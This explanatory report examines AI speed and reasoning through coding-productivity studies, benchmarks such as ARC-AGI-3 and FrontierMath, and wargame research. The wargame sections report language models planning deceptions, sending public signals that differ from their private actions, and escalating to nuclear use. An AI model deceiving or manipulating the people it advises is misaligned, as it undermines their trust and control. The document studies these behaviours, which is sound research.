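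The company finished twice as many changes per month, even though each AI-written change seems to have taken longer. Developers can do this by starting the next change while the last one waits for review. The distinction between throughput and wall-clock time applies to organisations as well as to chips. A customer waiting for one particular repair may see no improvement, even when the company finishes more changes overall.

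The amount of software that reaches users has increased much less than the amount of code written. An economist at MIT told MIT Sloan that people report doing in minutes what used to take a day. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the results of such time savings in the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increase for developers who used all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

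| Output | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The data exclude software that companies write for internal use and measure quality only indirectly. Developers who put more into each release would also look less productive in these data than they are.

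Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which the slowest stage holds back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value this low means not very easily. In a simplified model with one stage and equal weights, where X is the amount of AI-written code and H the human work at the next stage, output is

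Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, which equals 1/(1 + 3). With X and H both at 1, output is 1. If X doubles, output rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%, to the cube root of 2, because the first term disappears.

This ceiling is much lower than the factor of two that Amdahl's law gives for a job that is half writing. The formula holds human work at the next stage fixed, while Amdahl's law assumes that people use the time saved on writing to do the rest of the next job. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether a company moves people from writing to reviewing or has them write more code for the same reviewers.

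Agents also have to wait for the people who direct them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge these outcomes, so the share is approximate. An intervention may take a person only a minute, but waiting for it can delay the job much longer. An agent that stops for guidance at 7 p.m., after half an hour's work, may have to wait until 9 the next morning. If it then needs another half hour, the job has taken 15 hours. Running the model 14 times faster, as Ultrafast does, would shorten that by less than an hour.

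### Can AI clear the bottlenecks too?

These limits all assume that the slow stages stay slow. But AI can also review code, write tests and answer colleagues' questions, and a company can reorganise so that people do only what AI can't. In Amdahl's law, this raises p, the share of the job that AI speeds up. If p rises from 50% to 95%, the maximum speedup for the whole job rises from 2 times to 20 times.

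The Bun port shows that this can work. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he mostly checked that the process was working and changed the instructions when it wasn't. A person who had to approve a million lines one by one would have taken far longer than 11 days.

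But the Bun project was unusually easy to check. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and the team already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked for either language. Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests and the reviewers, and the team had to fix them later. A company designing a new product has no old version to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the product should do before an agent can test it.

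At OpenAI, getting help with faulty experiments seems to have become less of a bottleneck. Several teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI still expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and, along with computing power, become the important bottlenecks.

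The evidence on code review is less clear, because the company that He and colleagues studied kept up partly by having people look at less of the code. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half, though the number of pull requests grew substantially.

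AI reviewers save work if they catch the faults people would have caught. Otherwise, the company has only put off some of the work until the faults appear. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't cover faults that take months to appear or the time developers will need to change code that nobody on the team fully understands.

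Other studies also find less human review where there is more automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. For contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

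When people do review AI-written code, it may take them more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes. Neither result suggests that AI has made careful human review faster. So far, companies seem to have saved review time mainly by handing reviews to machines or skipping them.

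### Experiments, data and institutions

Some stages of work can't be done on a computer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei argues that experiments take time, data may be missing, and institutions move slowly, so AI's effect will "eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". He suggests considering the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when only intelligence increases. The return may be high for a mathematician, but it is close to zero for somebody waiting for a permit.

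Amodei still thinks powerful AI could speed up discoveries in biology at least tenfold. In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, he writes that this would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His definition of powerful AI includes working at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Amdahl's law, an AI that is 100 times as fast makes the whole process ten times as fast only if it speeds up at least 91% of the work. An AI that is 10 times as fast would have to speed up all of it, including the growth of cells and the follow-up of patients. Faster thinking alone is therefore unlikely to produce the tenfold gain. The AI would also have to reduce the number of experiments needed or run more at once.

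Readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei was too cautious in the essay. One doubted that anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around the bottlenecks he discusses. Another suggested that human-like robots could make real-life experiments at least ten times faster. That speedup is plausible for the parts of an experiment that people do by hand. But if handling samples takes 60% of an experiment and waiting for cells to grow takes 40%, robots that handle samples ten times as fast make the whole experiment only 2.2 times as fast.

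The first reader's point about getting around bottlenecks is stronger. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast its designer thinks. Suppose one candidate drug in ten works and a company tests them one after another. On average, it needs ten trials, or 50 years, to find one that works. If better reasoning raised the success rate to one in two, it would need two trials, or ten years, even though no trial would run faster. A model that thought a hundred times as fast but chose no better would save almost none of the 50 years.

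## What do benchmark scores show about reasoning, and what do they miss?

As the drug-trial example suggests, how well models reason matters at least as much as how fast. Most of the evidence on how well they reason comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. A model's score on a reasoning benchmark is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. A high score is evidence of reasoning under the outcome definition, provided the tasks were new to the model and the marking was correct.

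Benchmark scores usually don't measure speed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems that gives each model four runs per problem and up to a million tokens per run. A run that used all the tokens would take about five hours at 54 tokens a second and 22 minutes at 750, but would earn the same score at either speed. Retries can also raise a score. If a problem counts as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds, a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt scores 59%.

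Epoch AI publishes its limits, but the most impressive results in mathematics have come from inside AI companies. Epoch AI notes that these companies have disclosed little about the experiments that produced those results, so outsiders can't tell how long the models worked or how often they failed.

### Counting moves instead of seconds

ARC-AGI-3 is unusual because its score compares the efficiency of models with that of people. It is the third benchmark in the series that began with the coloured-grid ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's own studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.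 The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that general knowledge wouldn't help.

An action is a move that affects the game. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)², capped at 115%

A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total score and the first a fifteenth, so a model that completes only the first three can score at most 40%. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the person needed.

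The human figures come from nearly 500 members of the public, who played in a test centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level was at first the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize changed it to the median because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could meet.

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. In the foundation's table for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On one game, only two of twelve players got through the last level, so its baseline comes from those two people. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed a level, which sets a stricter standard than the average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled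 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50% on the 55 games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose to 1.5% with Opus 4.8, 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and, in July, about 30% with Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

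The test conditions changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a reworded prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward between moves. Models could already do this under the original prompt, which told them that their whole reply would be carried over, but perhaps fewer did. The new wording is unlikely to explain much of a rise from half a percent to more than 60%.

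Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise comes from practice on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump with Opus 5, and The Decoder speculates that targeted training data and reinforcement learning may have caused it. The foundation has reason to worry about this because it believes the same thing happened to its two earlier benchmarks.

### Two scores for one model on one day

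On the day it published the 62.7% score, ARC Prize published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The scores differed because the two harnesses differed in what they let the model remember.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model sees the game, chooses a move and can write notes to keep. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's researchers studied this harness in July and found that their model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the model could also no longer see its earliest moves.

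The Provider Adapter harness allows two features that the model's developer built for its own products. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary so the model doesn't run out of context space. Neither includes hints about the games.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
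|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 96.7% with its memory intact and the reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the memory. For this model on these games, retaining earlier conclusions helped more than additional reasoning about each move.

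OpenAI had already shown a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it turned on both features. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer.

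His distinction seems sensible, because a custom harness can contain much of its designer's intelligence. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Its designers had tuned it on a few public games, and the improvement didn't carry over.

Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The 62.7% is for comparing models under identical conditions, and the 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get, but mixing the two is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

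Newer models have appeared since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, a general ranking of models. On the Provider Adapter, though, a newer model can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### Was Astra faster than the players?

Astra learned the games from less experience than most people need. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than machines, even once machines could finish the games. It now says it was wrong about leading models, which play about as efficiently as people once they have learned the rules.

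Astra's notes give some idea of how. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction, and listed planned moves in order. A player who can work out a move's consequences in notes doesn't need to use an action to discover them.

Action efficiency counts actions, not time, although ARC Prize describes it as how quickly people solved each game. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this "zero-cost internal computation". A model that thinks for an hour to save one move will therefore get a higher score.

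The human players, by contrast, had an incentive to play quickly rather than to save moves. They received a flat fee of roughly $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and staff asked them to wrap up any game after 20 minutes. They also had no scratch pad, whereas a model can use its chain of thought as one. Astra may therefore have used fewer actions partly because it had no time limit.

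We can't tell from the available figures whether Astra or the human players were faster. Across all the games tested, successful players took a median of 8.1 minutes. Astra normally writes about 38 tokens a second, so to match them it would have to write fewer than about 18,500 tokens per game. Its average cost of about $340 per game makes that unlikely, although that also covers the text it read. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the runs with memory were 3.66 times as fast and used half the tokens. The model wrote at the same speed in both, but finished sooner with memory because it didn't have to rediscover what it already knew.

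The foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost roughly 27 times as much per game. This gap is weak evidence about long-run costs, because AI prices tend to fall and a person's fee pays mostly for their time.

### Practised puzzles and faulty questions

A score is evidence of reasoning only if the model didn't already learn the answers in training. Benchmark designers call this problem contamination, and keeping the test secret doesn't fully prevent it. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or any colours. But the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use.

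This doesn't mean that the model had seen the secret puzzles. The foundation describes an easier way to prepare a model, in which a developer has it invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a new one is unlikely to be very different from one in training. The model still has to find an answer, but it needs much less ability to handle unfamiliar problems. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the secret games deliberately different from the public ones, and harder.

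Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers. Epoch AI says the first three range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and the fourth is research-level. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

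Scores on Tier 4 rose very quickly. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, puts the best score at about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's own figure for the 43 corrected problems is 97.6%. The corrections explain some of the increase, but they can't explain most of it, because more than half of FrontierMath's problems didn't need correcting.

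A test that lasted fourteen months is now almost useless for ranking the best models, because they can all get close to full marks. It was never much use for measuring speed either, since one model could take ten minutes per problem and another ten hours, and both could score 98%.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing AI on unsolved problems avoids contamination, because no training text can contain the answer. Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom took this approach with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, picked them from 652 still open in August 2026. He wanted the hardest and most interesting, so that a human solution to any of them would deserve publication in a leading journal.

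In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A separate checker confirms that the proof is valid and proves exactly the statement that was set. Passing these checks meets the valid-steps definition of reasoning, at least for the finished proof.

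*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, a score of 3%. Although this is far below the 98% on Tier 4, two publishable results on problems that specialists had left open would be an excellent few days' work for a mathematician. The two results cost at most $600 in total, and the whole run, including the failures, could have cost up to $20,400.

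The budget also affects the score. One copy writing at Astra's normal speed for 72 hours would produce about ten million tokens. If a million tokens cost more than about $30, the money would run out before the 72 hours were up, so a price cut could raise the score without any change in the model.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, or a quarter. Many of the solutions came at once that month, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. That share can't be compared with the earlier 3%, because OpenAI used a different model and didn't work under Epoch AI's limits. OpenAI could also choose which results to publish, whereas Epoch AI counts every failure.

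Verification of the manuscripts is incomplete. Many include Lean proofs, which a program can check, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Bloom did this by hand for the software-translated statements in FrontierMath Erdős. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and experts need time to read several hundred research papers. AI has produced results faster than people can check them, as it did with code at the company that He and colleagues studied.

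The age of a problem doesn't show how much time people spent on it. Many experts have tried and failed to solve some old problems, while hardly any have tried others. Earlier in 2026, an amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem. If the model took an hour, someone could claim that it was half a million times as fast as mathematicians, but that would count all 60 years as time spent working on the problem. For earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises the question of how hard humans had tried before. Without an answer, there is no human time to compare with the model's.

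Even so, the results are strong evidence that models can reach conclusions that weren't in their training data. Models have produced proofs that nobody had written before, which is hard to explain if they only retrieve what people have written. By July 2026, Epoch AI considered some of AI's autonomous contributions to mathematics highly significant.

### Tests on which newer models did worse

Models often do worse on problems that differ from those they were trained on. The maze and puzzle experiments described earlier found this, mostly in older or very small models. The Duke harness, which is software built around a model, had the same weakness. It worked on games that resembled its examples and failed on others.

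In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London says that most tests, including the ARC puzzles, check whether a machine behaves like an intelligent human. He wanted one that didn't use people as the standard, so he built a test based on compression. His team published it in *Nature Communications*.

Zenil's team started from the idea that understanding data means finding a short description of it. A string that repeats "01" fifty times has 100 digits, but a program of a few words can produce it. A random string has no description much shorter than itself. The team tested whether models could find such descriptions, work backwards from data to the process that generated them, and continue or produce short sequences. By Zenil's definition, a superintelligent system would do this flawlessly and predict everything that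 isn't random, which he admits no human could do.

The team tested leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil takes this as a sign that developers tune their models for tests that people find impressive. That is a fair warning against treating benchmark progress as progress in everything. But a decline on one test doesn't show that tuning caused it, and the team couldn't have tested GPT-6 Astra, which didn't exist when the article appeared in June 2026. People can't do the task perfectly either, so the models' failures don't show that they reason worse than people.

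Zenil is less dismissive than his result suggests, and says the idea that pattern matching and more data can produce intelligence has turned out more right than he expected. He also argues that the systems now solving mathematical problems aren't pure language models, because developers have connected them to programs that work with exact rules. For example, the FrontierMath Erdős harness includes a proof checker and algebra software, so any score on it reflects the language model and these tools together.

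### Why mathematics and code may be special

The most striking results all come from fields in which a program can check the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation is that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and exact feedback on correctness is available. Reinforcement learning depends on that feedback, which proofs in Lean and code with tests readily provide. Building a similar source of feedback for a new field takes money, data and labour, so progress there depends on whether a company finds it worthwhile.

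Automatic checking also helps when the model is in use. A model with a proof checker can discard a hundred failed proofs and return the one that passes, which saves a lot of time, as the worked example of time per correct result showed. Someone who drafts a merger plan or a diplomatic letter has no such checker and may not learn for years whether the work was good. Models that are accurate and fast in mathematics are therefore not necessarily accurate or fast at that kind of work.

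The foundation goes too far when it adds that human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field, since experienced doctors reason better about illness than about tax law. But people do seem to need far fewer examples before they can think usefully about something new, and ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure that ability.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore the best argument that AI's strength extends beyond mathematics and code. The games require no specialist knowledge, and the model had to find the goal by itself. But the games still have much in common with mathematics. A program decides when a level is complete, so developers can train models on imitations of the games. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games also don't change while the model thinks, and no opponent takes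 advantage of the delay.

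## How well do models plan against opponents and against the clock?

In poker, diplomacy and war, other players respond to each move, and the clock may keep running while someone thinks. These activities require strategic competence, which is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps despite incomplete information, delayed feedback and other actors who respond. A model can be excellent at proofs and puzzles without this ability.

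### What opponents add to a problem

In chess, both players see the whole board, so the difficulty lies mostly in working out how the other side will reply. Poker players hide their cards, and the best play is often a mixture of moves. Suppose a player bets $100 into a pot that already holds $100. An opponent who calls the bet wins $200 if it was a bluff and loses $100 if it wasn't. If one third of such bets are bluffs, calling gains nothing on average:

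1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = 0

In poker, bluffing more often means losing money to opponents who always call, but a player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every bet. No single bet is correct, so a benchmark with one right answer per question can't test how well a model plans against opponents.

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, adds promises that nobody can enforce. Players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A threat works only if others believe it. Unlike in a puzzle, having fewer options can therefore help, because a player who gives up the option to back down can make a threat more believable.

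Specialised programs have beaten strong players at many competitive games. Deep Blue did so at chess in 1997, and Pluribus at six-player poker in 2019. Also in 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game played in real time. In 2022, Meta's Cicero used a language model to negotiate with people in the game Diplomacy, but a separate planning program helped choose its moves. Developers built each of these systems for one game, so their results are weak evidence of how well a general language model plays when it gets the rules in a prompt.

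General models adjust to their opponents. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises an earlier tournament, which Payne helped run, of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Claude was more flexible. The models played other models and simple programs, so the tournament doesn't show how they would do against people.

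### From the first wargames to Payne's nuclear crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, had five language models make decisions for invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

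Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which had 329 turns in all and no human players. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Each turn had three phases:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
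2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

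| Wins against other models | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 played with restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents exploited this. It became far more aggressive when a scenario set a final turn. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900.

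This result is important if it holds up, because a safety test without deadlines would have missed the change. But the sample is small, and a gap as large as GPT-5.2's would appear about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

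After a nuclear threat or strike by one model, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

### Accidents and incentives in the game

Three of Payne's games ended in all-out nuclear war. A model deliberately chose it in one, and simulated accidents caused the other two. To represent an accident, Payne's program replaced an action with a more severe one. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents could only escalate. They happened to 5–15% of nuclear-level actions, moved them up by one to three steps, and occurred 46 times in the 21 games.

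In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, scored at 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Payne states this clearly, yet he also cites these games as proof that GPT was "willing to reach 1000", which they don't show. In the game with the 725, GPT announced that action and then chose it, and the program raised it to 1,000. The opponent had some reason to doubt the announcement, because GPT had bluffed the turn before. Payne nevertheless presents this as a surprise attack by a model that had taught its opponent to expect restraint.

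The LessWrong post also objects that aggression won games, so a model that escalated may simply have identified a winning strategy. The model wouldn't suffer the consequences of a nuclear strike, and the result doesn't show that it would give a real president the same advice.

Escalation also depends on the design of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. They expected escalation because of the studies by Rivera's group and Payne, but the players avoided war over several turns. The players did carry out nuclear demonstrations.

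*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with people in geopolitical simulations and found that both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The people were in the middle of the range. Gemini and Claude escalated most, while ChatGPT stayed fairly stable. In political decisions, most models favoured coordination and diplomacy, much as people did. Escalation over several rounds is therefore poor evidence that models are more warlike than people.

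### Does a good argument show good judgement?

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, some of it very perceptive. They discussed reputation, guessed at each other's motives and planned deceptions. He considers Claude's reasoning comparable to graduate-level analysis.

But the models often failed to act on what they had written. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a nuclear strike. It still predicted only a threat, and lost that turn. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In a game without a deadline, GPT wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but hadn't used this to improve its predictions. It went on making the same mistakes.

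These failures show that the quality of a model's written analysis is a poor guide to the quality of the decision that follows. They don't prove that the models lack judgement, since people also see dangers and ignore them. As the maze experiments showed, the text before an answer need not describe how the model reached it. Forecasts are better evidence because researchers can check them. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions of its opponents' actions were fairly accurate, with an average error of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. The models made their most damaging errors when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved.

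A model with good judgement should also make the same decision when irrelevant details change. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested this by giving nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds, varying only the language of the prompt, and asking only for the tenth move. The model led the only side with nuclear weapons, so it could win by launching them without any risk of retaliation. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The benchmark paper also cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decision.

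*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and much less when it emphasised norms. Some sensitivity of this kind is reasonable, because a good adviser would also respond to a leader's stated aims. But it also lets whoever writes the prompt strongly influence the advice, so a leader who wants a reason to escalate can probably get one.

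Specialists disagree about how much such games reveal. A commentary on the military affairs site War on the Rocks praises Payne's many turns and separate phases, but considers it sweeping to conclude from his results that AI must create dangerous new paths to escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that his abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author instead supplies a model with military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human wargames, then uses it to explore specific situations such as a crisis over Taiwan in 2030. This use is more sensible because human analysts can check each suggestion against what they know.

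### When the world doesn't wait

Payne set deadlines in turns, and the game waited while the models wrote. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by building three games that advance at a fixed rate. In Freeway, the player crosses a road full of cars. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, the player cooks with a partner who doesn't wait. If the model hasn't chosen a move in time, the game makes a default one, such as continuing straight ahead.

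The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on hardware. The most relaxed setting allowed 32,000 tokens per move and the strictest 4,000. They ran each of three designs 32 times per game and setting. A planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and thought for as long as it needed. A reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of thought. The third design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning.

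Averaged over the games, the planning agent scored 0.92 out of 1 under the least time pressure and 0.05 under the most. Its plans were often good but out of date. In one case, it drove the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. AgileThinker's score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent acted in time but couldn't plan ahead, and its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

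Even the strictest setting allowed a long time by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 4,000 tokens took over three minutes. At 750 tokens a second, they would take about five seconds, which is still far too long for a game like Snake at normal human speed. Wen and colleagues compared agent designs with each other and didn't compare agents with people. But a model that needs minutes for each move isn't faster than a person at these games, even though it writes far faster than anyone can type.

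More recent work suggests that training is a large part of the problem. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, another road-crossing game. They allowed as few as 50 tokens per move. A version trained on games that waited for each move lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure.

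The researchers then changed the training in three ways. The game no longer waited for the model, new observations arrived while it was reasoning, and the time per move shrank gradually from 1,600 tokens. At 50 tokens per move in Snake, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.85. On a Snake task not used in training, it rose from 0.01 to 0.60.

Fifty tokens take about a second at ordinary speeds, which is much closer to human reaction times. The games are simple, and the researchers trained the model specifically for them. Still, a much smaller model learned to avoid the planning agent's collapse in the earlier study, so that collapse can't be a fixed limit of language models.

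### Why a better model can lose to a faster one

A decision made under time pressure is useful only if it is right and the situation hasn't changed in the meantime. Suppose that half of all situations change every h seconds. A model that is right with probability p and needs d seconds then makes a useful decision with probability

p × 2^(−d/h)

Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and needs 8 seconds, while a weak one is right 60% of the time and needs 2. If situations have a half-life of 4 seconds, meaning half of them change within that time, the strong model makes a useful decision 23% of the time, compared with 42% for the weak one. If the half-life is a minute, the strong model leads by 82% to 59%. The two are equal at a half-life of about 10 seconds.

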